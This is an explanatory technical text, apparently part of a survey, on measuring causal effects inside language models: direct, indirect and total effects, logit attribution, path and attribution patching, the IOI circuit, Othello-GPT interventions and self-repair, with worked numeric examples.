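McGrath and colleagues use the same words with the component as the cause. The prompt u stays the same, and the researcher changes a component Z from its normal value z to another value z′. Let M stand for all the other components, and m(u) for their values in the normal run. The effects on the output Y are

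total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

To measure the total effect of changing Z, the researcher lets everything after Z respond. To measure the direct effect, the researcher holds every other component at its original value, so the change can reach the logits only along the residual stream. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves Z at its original value, z, and sets the other components to the values they take when Z changes.

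McGrath and colleagues describe a prompt that combines the name Honus Wagner with the words "professionally plays the sport of", where the right answer is "baseball". An attention layer can directly affect the logit of "baseball" by writing to the residual stream at the last token, but its output at "Wagner" can affect that logit only if a later attention head moves the information to the last position. Components late in the computation therefore tend to have large direct effects, while earlier ones act mainly through other components. A component that identifies Wagner as a baseball player could have a direct effect of zero even if the model could not answer without it.

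These definitions overlap with those of mediation analysis, but the names differ. Vig and colleagues wrote a neuron's "man" value into the "nurse" run, let later layers respond to it, and called the resulting change the natural indirect effect of the word. McGrath and colleagues would call the same number the total effect of the neuron. McGrath and colleagues' direct effect is the part that travels from the word to the neuron and then straight to the logits, with everything else unchanged. Pearl calls an effect along one chosen route a path-specific effect.

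### "Direct effect" for any result of an intervention

In looser usage, a direct effect is any change in the output after an intervention on a representation. "Direct" here means that the researcher changed the activation itself instead of inferring its influence from recorded data, whatever path the effect takes through the network. Later layers usually respond to the change, so the measured effect is usually a total effect.

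Most of the interventions described so far measure total effects, including the feature ablations in Gemma and the steering of attention heads in Llama. How close a total effect is to a direct one can depend on the layer, as Elazar and colleagues' removal of grammatical properties from BERT shows. When they removed a property after the last layer, only the word-prediction layer came after the change, so the total effect was close to a direct one. When they removed part of speech from an early layer, later layers partly rebuilt it, and the measured drop in accuracy already included this recovery.

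The total effect is the right quantity for predicting how an intervention will change the model's behaviour. It is less suitable for finding which component wrote the answer into the residual stream, because it combines each component's own contribution with the responses of later components.

### A worked example

Consider a network whose input u is either 0 or 1. It has three internal variables, R, A and B, and an output y:

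R = u

A = u

B = max(0, u − A)

y = 2A + 2B

In normal operation A equals u, so B is always 0. The output is 0 when u = 0 and 2 when u = 1.

A probe on R predicts both the input and the output perfectly, but setting R to any value leaves y unchanged. Setting B to 1, by contrast, would raise y by 2, even though a probe on B can learn nothing because B is 0 on both inputs.

Now let u = 1 and set A to 0. If we hold B at 0, y falls from 2 to 0, so the direct effect of the change in A is −2. If B can respond, it becomes max(0, 1 − 0) = 1, and y = 2 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, as before, so the total effect is 0. For the indirect effect, we leave A at 1 and set B to 1, the value it takes when A is 0. This raises y to 4, an effect of +2. B compensates fully for the loss of A in this example, but in real models the compensation is only partial.

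In mediation analysis, the cause is the change in the input u from 0 to 1, and A is the mediator. The natural direct effect is the change in y when u becomes 1 but A stays at 0, its value on the reference input. B then becomes 1 and y rises from 0 to 2, so the effect is 2. For the natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense, u stays at 0 and A becomes 1. Then B = max(0, 0 − 1) = 0 and y = 2, so this effect is also 2. The total effect of the input change is 2 rather than the sum of these two effects, because the effect of A depends on what B does.

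| Cause | What stays fixed | Name of the effect | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R changes to any value | u | Total effect of R | 0 |
| A changes from 1 to 0 | u = 1 and B = 0 | Direct effect of A | −2 |
| A changes from 1 to 0 | u = 1; B responds | Total effect of A | 0 |
| B changes from 0 to 1, as it does when A is 0 | u = 1 and A = 1 | Indirect effect of A | +2 |
| u changes from 0 to 1 | Nothing | Total effect of the input | 2 |
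| u changes from 0 to 1 | A at 0, its value on the reference input | Natural direct effect around A | 2 |
| u changes from 0 to 1 | A at 1 | Controlled direct effect with A = 1 | 0 |
| u changes from 0 to 1 | A and B at 0, their values on the reference input | Natural direct effect around A and B | 0 |
| A changes from 0 to 1, as it does when u changes | u = 0; B responds | Natural indirect effect through A (Pearl) | 2 |
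| A changes from 0 to 1, as it does when u changes | u = 1; B responds | Natural indirect effect through A (Vaidvanathan and colleagues) | 0 |

A researcher could report "the direct effect involving A" as −2, 2 or 0, and each figure would be correct under some definition. The value 2 is especially easy to misread because it measures the effect of the input while A stays at 0, not the influence of A.

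A report of a direct effect must therefore name the cause, the values it changes from and to, the outcome, and everything the researcher held fixed. A complete report for the change in A would be "On input 1, changing A from 1 to 0 while holding B at 0 lowers y by 2."

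## Measuring a component's direct effect on the output

A component's direct effect on the logits depends only on the vector it adds to the residual stream. The steps after the last layer are almost linear, so researchers can compute this effect for every component from the activations of one ordinary run. They call this direct logit attribution.

### Direct logit attribution

Let z be the residual stream at the final token position after the last layer. It is the sum of the embedding, c₀, and the outputs that attention heads and MLPs have added at that position:

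z = c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ

Before computing the logits, the model normalises z. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied uses RMSNorm, which divides z by a single number, σ, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. If z has d coordinates, σ is the square root of their mean square:

σ = √((z₁² + … + z_d²) / d)

The unembedding matrix has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiply each column by the learned constants, and write u for the column of "Rome" minus the column of "Paris". The logit difference between the two is then

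logit difference = z·u / σ = (c₀·u + c₁·u + … + cₙ·u) / σ

Each term cᵢ·u / σ is the direct logit attribution of one component, and together the terms add up to the logit difference. If we change one component's output from c to c′ and hold σ and all the other outputs at their original values, only one term changes:

direct effect = (c′ − c)·u / σ

For zero ablation, c′ = 0, so the direct effect is the component's attribution with the sign reversed. For other ablations, the direct effect also includes the replacement value's contribution. McGrath and colleagues consider this contribution negligible if the replacement comes from well-chosen prompts.

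GPT-2 uses an older normalisation, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned constant vector. The subtraction is linear and the constant is the same on every prompt, so the derivation still works.

Suppose that the residual stream has only two coordinates, that u = (2, 1), and that the model has processed "The Colosseum is in" with one attention head and one MLP:

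| Component | Output c | c·u | Attribution c·u / σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Attention head | (4, −2) | 6 | 1.2 |
| MLP | (2, 1) | 5 | 1.0 |
| Sum (z) | (7, 1) | 15 | 3.0 |

Here σ = √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5. If the head's output on "The Louvre is in" is (−1, −2), patching in that value changes the head's term from 1.2 to −0.8, so the direct effect is −2.0 and the logit difference falls from 3 to 1.

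### What the calculation leaves out

The real model recomputes σ whenever z changes. In the example, with σ frozen, zero ablation of the head has a direct effect of −1.2, reducing the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.8. But when the model recomputes σ without the head, z is (3, 3) and σ is 3, so the logit difference is 9 / 3 = 3.0, unchanged. Removing the head made the residual stream shorter, and normalisation then enlarged the remaining terms. The example exaggerates the problem because one head supplies a large part of a sum with very few terms. In a model with hundreds of components, removing one usually changes σ much less.

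Freezing σ also leaves out a component's effect through the length of z. A component that writes a large vector at right angles to u has an attribution of zero, even though it increases σ and so shrinks the logit difference.

The larger omission is the influence of components at earlier token positions. A component at "Colosseum", for example, can affect the logits only through a later attention head. A direct effect is defined with that head's output held at its original value, so the component's direct effect is exactly zero.

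Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measured how much of each MLP neuron's effect on the output is direct in Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023. Their prompt named Barcelona and asked for its country, and they patched in activations from a prompt about Beijing. Counting each neuron separately at each token position, they found that the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0. Among neurons that had any direct effect, the median was 0.77. They conclude that measuring direct effects takes little compute but cannot locate components that affect the output only through other components.

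A researcher can also multiply the whole residual stream after some middle layer by u / σ, skipping the remaining layers. This is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It shows which tokens already have high logits at that layer, but not how later layers use the residual stream.

### Path patching

The direct effect follows one path from a component to the logits, and the total effect follows all of them. Path patching lets a researcher choose any set of paths in between. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the general procedure with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose outputs both go into a residual stream:

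output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times because there are four paths from input to output. The procedure gives each path its own copy of the input:

output = f₁(f₀(x₁) + x₂) + f₀(x₃) + x₄

If all four copies are equal, the network behaves normally. To send a change along a single path, the researcher changes only that path's copy.

Suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(h) = h², and the input changes from 1 to 0. When every copy of the input is 1, the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12.

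| Copies set to 0 | Path that carries the change | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | From f₀ straight to the output | 10 | −2 |
| x₁ | From f₀ through f₁ to the output | 4 | −8 |
| x₁ and x₃ | Both | 2 | −10 |

The direct effect of changing f₀'s output from 2 to 0 is therefore −2, and its total effect is −10.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching mainly to test hypotheses about which paths in a network matter for a behaviour. The researcher keeps the original input on the paths that are supposed to matter, feeds a different input to all the others, and measures how much the output changes. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. They score a hypothesis at 100% if the output never changes and 0% if it changes as much as it would with every path under study treated as unimportant.

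They applied the test to induction, the tendency of a language model to continue repeated text. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the simplest account, a first-layer head records at "athan" that the previous token was "N". A second-layer head at the final "N" then finds this record, attends to "athan" and copies it. In a small two-layer model without MLPs, the paths in this account scored 28.2%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing the heads to match several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the second-layer heads also seemed to favour any token that had appeared before and was likely to recur. Including the paths for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5%.

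A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the model may also use others. Suppose a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical heads. A hypothesis that names just enough heads to form a majority scores 100%, even though it omits the other heads the model uses.

### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching in a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The study examined how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

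One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that carry out roughly these steps. In the table, "John" and "Mary" refer to the example sentence.

| Type of head | Number | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
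| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Send a similar signal, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | The final token | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The final token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
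| Backup name mover | 8 | The final token | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward. For each prompt they made a second version with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and no answer stood out. To measure one head's direct effect at the final token, they then:

1. ran the model on both versions and saved the activations;
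2. ran the original prompt again with that head's output taken from the second version and every other head held at its saved value;
3. compared the resulting logit difference with the original one.

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, counting from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

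In step 2, Wang and colleagues held the other heads fixed but recomputed the MLPs and normalisation. Their measure of direct effect therefore includes paths from the head through later MLPs, which McGrath and colleagues' definition excludes. In the two-layer example above, if f₀ is a head and f₁ is an MLP, the direct effect of f₀ is −2 by McGrath and colleagues' definition and −10 by Wang and colleagues'.

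A large direct effect did not show what the three heads, called name movers, were doing, so Wang and colleagues examined each one further. At the final token, the heads gave the right name an average of 59% of their attention. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a head writes when it attends there, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

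The researchers next looked for heads that change what the name movers attend to. They patched paths from each earlier head to the name movers' queries and recomputed everything after the queries. This identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four together increased the name movers' attention to the first "John" and reduced their attention to "Mary".

S-inhibition heads carry information about both the repeated name and its position, and position matters more. When the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with other names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they instead reversed the order in which the two names first appeared, it fell to −0.99, so the model favoured "John".

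The same backward search from the S-inhibition heads led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and from there to the previous-token heads. Ranking heads by their direct effect on the logits could not have found these nine, because they act at positions before the final token.

The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average output. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers also came close to the full model's performance, so this score cannot show that a circuit is complete. A harder test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still agree. Wang and colleagues searched for the worst cases and found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09.

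GPT-2 small is an old model, and its circuit does not transfer unchanged even to GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads there that directly affect the logits, but some of them did not attend to either name.

### Attribution patching

To patch every component separately, a researcher needs a new run for each one. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from three passes through the network. Two forward passes record each activation a on the original prompt and its value a′ on the other prompt. A backward pass then computes the gradient g, the rate at which the output measure changes as each coordinate of a changes. The estimate is

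effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a)·g

The formula resembles direct logit attribution. If we freeze σ and every later component, the gradient of the logit difference with respect to a component's output is exactly u / σ, and the formula gives the direct effect. In ordinary attribution patching, later components can change, so the gradient covers every path and the result approximates the total effect. The approximation assumes that the logit difference changes at a constant rate from a to a′.

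Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly with the patched activation. This assumption fails when a nonlinear function is saturated, meaning almost flat at the original activation. Suppose that a head divides its attention between two tokens, and that the weight on the first is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their scores. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If the patch lowers s to −6, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.03, but it actually falls by 0.995. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys for this reason. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

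A second error arises when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component's direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and an important component appears negligible. To guard against this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the cancellation depends on a particular layer, blocking that layer removes the cancellation from the corresponding estimate.

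The gradient can also overstate an effect. In the earlier worked example, y = 2A + 2B and B = max(0, u − A), so B compensates fully when A falls from 1 to 0 on input 1. But B's slope changes at A = 1, where common software sets it to zero, so the gradient estimate is −2 while the true total effect is 0.

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used it to find the components with the largest effects, and it took less compute than any alternative they tried, including patching components in random groups. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. They recommend using it as a filter and then actually patching the highest-ranked components. Patching rules out components whose effects the gradient overestimated, but it cannot recover components with large effects that ranked too low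 to be checked. They studied individual neurons and parts of attention heads, and they are less sure that the approximation works for whole layers, where a patch changes much more at once.

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later extension of the method to connections between components. This extension, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in an earlier component's output by the gradient at a later component's input. A refinement uses integrated gradients, which average the slope at several points between the original and patched values. In the attention example, averaging over enough points between s = 6 and s = −6 would include the steep middle of the curve and give nearly the correct answer.

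### Attribution graphs

Heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a map of their effects can be hard to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace effects between learned features instead. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs. Each of its features is active on relatively few inputs and is easier to describe than a neuron. They then run the replacement on one prompt, with the attention weights and normalisation factors frozen at their values from the original model's run on that prompt.

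With these quantities frozen, the input to each feature is a linear function of the features before it. The researchers can therefore give every connection in the graph an exact number:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × linear weight from s to t

The weight covers every route from s to t that does not pass through another feature, so each connection is a direct effect between two features, or between a feature and a logit, in the replacement model. Unlike McGrath and colleagues' direct effect, this one can cross token positions, because the frozen attention heads still carry information between them. For example, a feature at "Colosseum" can have a direct connection to the logit of "Rome".

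The attention weights are fixed in advance, so the graph does not show why a head attended to one token and not another. If the prompt changed enough to redirect attention, the graph's numbers would no longer apply. The replacement model may also reach the same answer as the original through different computations. To check a graph, the researchers intervene on its features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

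### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates a much broader effect. It estimates which words the residual stream at a given layer and token position makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

For a small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, the Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of the final residual stream changes. It includes every path through the layers in between. The researchers computed these matrices for a thousand prompts resembling ordinary training text, then averaged them over prompts, starting positions t and all positions t′ from t onward:

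J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t)

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation h by J_ℓ, then applies the model's usual normalisation and unembedding to rank all the tokens in the vocabulary. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens, which includes only the direct path along the residual stream. The Jacobian lens also includes the average response of the later layers.

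In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and the model only counted to five. In the middle layers, the lens ranked words such as "halfway" and "done" highly, though neither appeared in the prompt or the answer. In the last few layers, it switched to the token the model was about to write. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly uninterpretable. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

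The lens uses a linear approximation to estimate an activation's average total effect, not its direct effect on the current output. The researchers average across contexts to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from its particular use in one context, but this means that opposite effects can cancel. If a direction in the residual stream raised the logit of "Rome" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowered it by 2 in the other half, its average effect would be 0, and "Rome" would not appear in the lens. A word can also rank highly because of an activation's usual effect, even if the activation does not have that effect on the current prompt.

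## The argument that measured effects support causal claims

When researchers find that changing a representation changes the output, they usually conclude that the representation helps to cause the output. A probe alone cannot support this conclusion. The argument that an intervention can support it has four premises:

1. A network may make no use of a property that a probe can decode.
2. A network uses a property only if changing the property's representation would change the output.
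3. Researchers can change an activation exactly while keeping the input fixed, so a hidden common cause cannot explain the result.
4. If every other component stays at its original value, the change in the output is the contribution of the changed component alone.

Conclusion: a representation is a cause of the output if changing it changes the output.

### The case for each premise

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, establish premise 1 with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three digits, i, j and k, and computes three hidden values and an output:

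a = i + j

b = i + j + k

c = k

output = 0·a + 1·b + 0·c

The output is the sum of the digits. Both a and c have a weight of zero, even though probes can read i + j from a and k from c without error. These probes would seem to confirm that the network adds the first two digits and then the third, as a person might. On the digits 1, 2 and 3, the output is 6, and it stays 6 if we replace a with 9, its value on the digits 4, 5 and 6. A network that added a and c would instead output 9 + 3 = 12 after this change.

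Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. It uses activation patching to test whether the patched network gives the same answer as a proposed algorithm after the same swap. They tried it on a BERT model they had trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. One step in their proposed algorithm determines how the objects of the two sentences relate. Probes could decode this relation at nearly every location tested, and correcting for a control task did not qualitatively change the result. But interchange interventions succeeded at only a few locations, and the best was in layer 4, at the adjective describing the first sentence's object.

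The successful swaps are stronger evidence than the failed ones. Swapping a whole vector also swaps any other information it holds, so a swap can give the wrong answer even at a location where the network does use the relation.

Premise 2 draws on interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y when all other variables are held fixed. If no change to a representation could affect the output, it is hard to see what it would mean for the network to "use" it.

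Premise 2 is an "only if" claim, so it implies that the network does not use a property if changing the vector cannot have an effect. It does not imply that the network uses a named property whenever there is an effect, because the changed vector may carry other information. By Woodward's definition, an effect measured with everything else fixed does show that the vector is a cause.

Geiger and colleagues support premise 3 by pointing out that networks are "completely closed and controlled systems". The original run and the altered run use the same prompt and weights. They differ only in the activation the researcher overwrote, so any difference in the output must come from that change. This holds even for a single prompt. Researchers need many prompts only to learn how general the effect is.

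Premise 4 is needed for claims about a single component. A head's total effect includes the responses of later components, while its direct effect does not.

### Othello-GPT

A well-known test of whether a network uses a decodable property involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on which squares are empty and on the current colour of each disc.

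Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, and learned to predict the next one. It received no rules and no picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

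They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, only somewhat better than linear probes on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares after layer 7, compared with over 25% on the untrained network.

The success of a nonlinear probe does not show that the model computed the board. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes this possibility, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern.

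Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They chose a new board B′ that differed from the current one in a single square, kept the probe's weights fixed, and adjusted the activation x until the probe reported B′. Each adjustment was

x′ = x − α · ∂loss(probe(x), B′) / ∂x

where α sets the size of the step. They made the edit at the latest move after layer 4, let the next layer run, and repeated the edit after every remaining layer. A single edit was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.

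For an edited board with N legal moves, the researchers compared those moves with the model's top N predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. On 1,000 boards that legal play could produce, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, or from 134 wrong moves per 100 boards to about 6. On 1,000 boards that legal play could not produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

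Random damage to the activations could also have changed the predictions, but it would have been very unlikely to produce the legal moves for the edited board. The impossible boards also help address the worry about the probe. If the activations held only a sequence of moves, the edit might have worked by replacing one sequence with another, but no sequence of legal moves leads to an impossible board.

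The experiment measured a total effect, so it supports the claim that the model uses information about the board, but it does not isolate any component's contribution.

#### A linear code for the board

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation appeared essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear one in the same model by using probes that predicted "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" and "white". These linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white.

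The labels matter because a linear probe can add coordinates but cannot multiply them. Let p be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. The disc's colour is then p × m, with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can therefore read m directly, but only a nonlinear probe can compute the colour from p and m.

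Nanda and colleagues also replaced the gradient procedure with simple addition. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction.

| Study | Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gradient steps, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
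| Li and colleagues | Gradient steps, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Adding a direction to change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Adding a direction to erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether the linear probes recover anything not already available in a simple form from the input. The comparison probes receive only a record of the discs placed, without later changes of colour. For black and white, they score 76.8%, slightly better than the 74.5% for probes on the model's activations. For "mine" and "theirs", they score 80.8%, compared with 98.6% for the activation probes. The activation probes for "mine" and "theirs" therefore recover information about captures that a linear probe cannot get from the placements alone.

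Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. They describe their evidence as considerably stronger than that of earlier work. Finding similar features across the models makes it less likely that Othello-GPT was a special case, but it does not show that the models use those features.

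The model can also find legal moves without the board representation. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe could decode the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the logit lens ranked the legal moves at the top. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at the earlier layer, and this became more common toward the end. A simpler rule may be enough when most squares are full. Yet editing the board representation in 1,000 late-game positions gave an average of only 0.112 errors. The board representation can therefore change the model's choice even late in the game, when the model often does not seem to need the full board.

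### Causal efficacy as a condition on representation

Philosophers have used these experiments to ask whether models have genuine representations. Theorists usually posit representations to explain behaviour, and a state that has no influence on behaviour cannot help to explain it. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that if information in one brain area cannot reach any other part of the system, it does not affect the organism's behaviour, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a representation.

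Millière and Buckner list three conditions for representation, taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The state must carry information about a feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be able to misrepresent the feature. A probe tests only whether the state carries information. The Othello edits also test its influence on behaviour. They arguably produce misrepresentation as well, since the model chooses moves for a board that differs from the actual one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not require a capacity for misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves.

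Goldstein and Levinstein start from Jerry Fodor's requirement that mental representations have causal powers. They worry that the states a probe finds could be epiphenomenal, meaning the computation produces them but they do not affect behaviour. They take the Othello interventions as direct evidence against this. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and says it is reasonable to conclude that the model has a systematic understanding of the game.

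This stronger conclusion needs more than causal efficacy. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Fodor also required representations to influence behaviour in ways that match ordinary reasoning from beliefs and desires. They point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others, so success at the game may be weak evidence of whether a model can represent physical causes.

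### Effects calculated without an intervention

Direct logit attribution, like a probe, uses activations recorded during an ordinary run, without overwriting any of them. Yet it gives a causal quantity, while a probe's accuracy measures only a correlation.

Probing and direct logit attribution have different estimands, which Joshi and colleagues define as the quantities that would answer the researcher's question. For a probe, the estimand is how well the activations predict a label. For direct logit attribution, it is how much the logit difference would change if a component's output changed from c to c′ while everything else stayed fixed. The researcher knows the formula for the model's final steps, and putting c′ into it gives the same answer as freezing σ and the other components and overwriting c with c′ in the model.

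In the earlier example with two identical coordinates, h₁ = h₂ = s, the causal information comes from the weights. Recorded activations could not reveal which coordinate the later layers read, but if we can also see from the weights that the logit difference is 3h₂, we know that changing h₁ has no effect and that raising h₂ by 1 adds 3 to the logit difference.

Some of these calculations do not need a prompt. Nanda and colleagues multiplied each move's embedding by the matrices of Othello-GPT's first-layer attention heads to find the vector each head would write when it attended to that move. They compared these vectors with the direction for "empty" on the same square. For the most closely aligned heads, the average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite. So when one of these heads attends to a move, it lowers the reading for "empty" on that square. As expected from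 the calculation, a probe's accuracy at distinguishing empty squares from full ones rose from 76.8% before these heads to 98.9% after them.

Integrated gradients also have a causal meaning. Geiger and colleagues show that each slope in the average is the effect, per unit of increase, of a tiny increase in one activation. A researcher can compute these effects from the network's functions without running a separate experiment for each increase.

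Conversely, a researcher can perturb activations and still measure only a correlation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removes the directions that a linear probe uses to read the board after layer 5, then trains a new probe on what remains. Accuracy falls from 99.4% to 33%, no better than a random choice among three labels. This is good evidence that the layer contains no second linear copy of the board. But it does not show how the model's moves would change, because the experiment measures the probe's accuracy.

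| | Estimand: how well activations predict a property | Estimand: how the output would change |
|---|---|---|
| Activations left as they are | Accuracy of an ordinary probe | Direct logit attribution |
| Activations altered | Accuracy of a new probe after removing directions | Othello edits, activation patching |

### Which premises need testing

Premise 1 is secure because it requires only that a network can ignore a decodable property, as the three-digit network does. How often this happens in large models is an empirical question. Premise 3 is also secure as a claim about vectors, because if two runs differ only in one activation, that activation is responsible for any difference in the output. But the altered activation may not resemble one that an ordinary prompt would produce.

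Applying premise 2 requires care when an experiment finds no effect, because the premise refers to any change that could affect the output, while an experiment tests only particular changes. The total effect may also be close to zero because later components compensate, as McGrath and colleagues found when they removed attention layers.

Premise 4 is safe if it means only that the researcher measured the effect of one component with the others held at their original values. It is less safe as a claim about how much that component contributes in general, because its effect may depend on the values of the others. Woodward's definition of a direct cause allows the other variables to be fixed at any values, so a component with no direct effect at the original values may still be a direct cause.

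The size of an effect does not show which property the changed vector represents, so naming that property also requires separate evidence. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, a network adds the digits 3, 4, 5 and 2 by first computing 3 + 4 and 5 + 2. Both hidden values are 7 and contribute equally to the output, so integrated gradients gives them the same score, although they represent sums of different digits.

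Even after a successful edit, we may not know exactly which property the edited direction represents. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers trained on several variants of Othello. Board directions from a probe for one variant can change the model's predicted board in another variant almost as well as that variant's own directions, even when the two sets of directions are only moderately similar. A direction can therefore work well in an intervention without being the one that best fits the model's own representation.

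The original Othello-GPT experiment left a similar uncertainty. Li and colleagues described the board in terms of black and white, and their edits worked almost perfectly. Nanda and colleagues later found that "mine" and "yours" described the same activations much more simply. On any single turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes whose disc it is, so the success of the edits could not show which description was better.

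## Self-repair: when direct and total effects disagree

In language models, the total effect of removing a component is often much smaller than its direct effect, which is the loss of what the component itself adds to the logits. The total effect also includes changes in later components. Removal may disrupt those that depend on the missing component, which would add to the loss, but later components also respond in ways that offset part of it. Researchers call this offsetting response self-repair.

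### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects for every attention and MLP layer of their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, like the one about Honus Wagner, and tracked the logit of the model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit. They calculated the direct effect from the ordinary run and measured the total effect by resample ablation.

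The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers, and for most prompts and layers the direct effect was larger. To find out why, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and recalculated what every later layer contributed directly to the logit. They then added up the changes:

compensation = Σ (contribution after ablation − contribution before)

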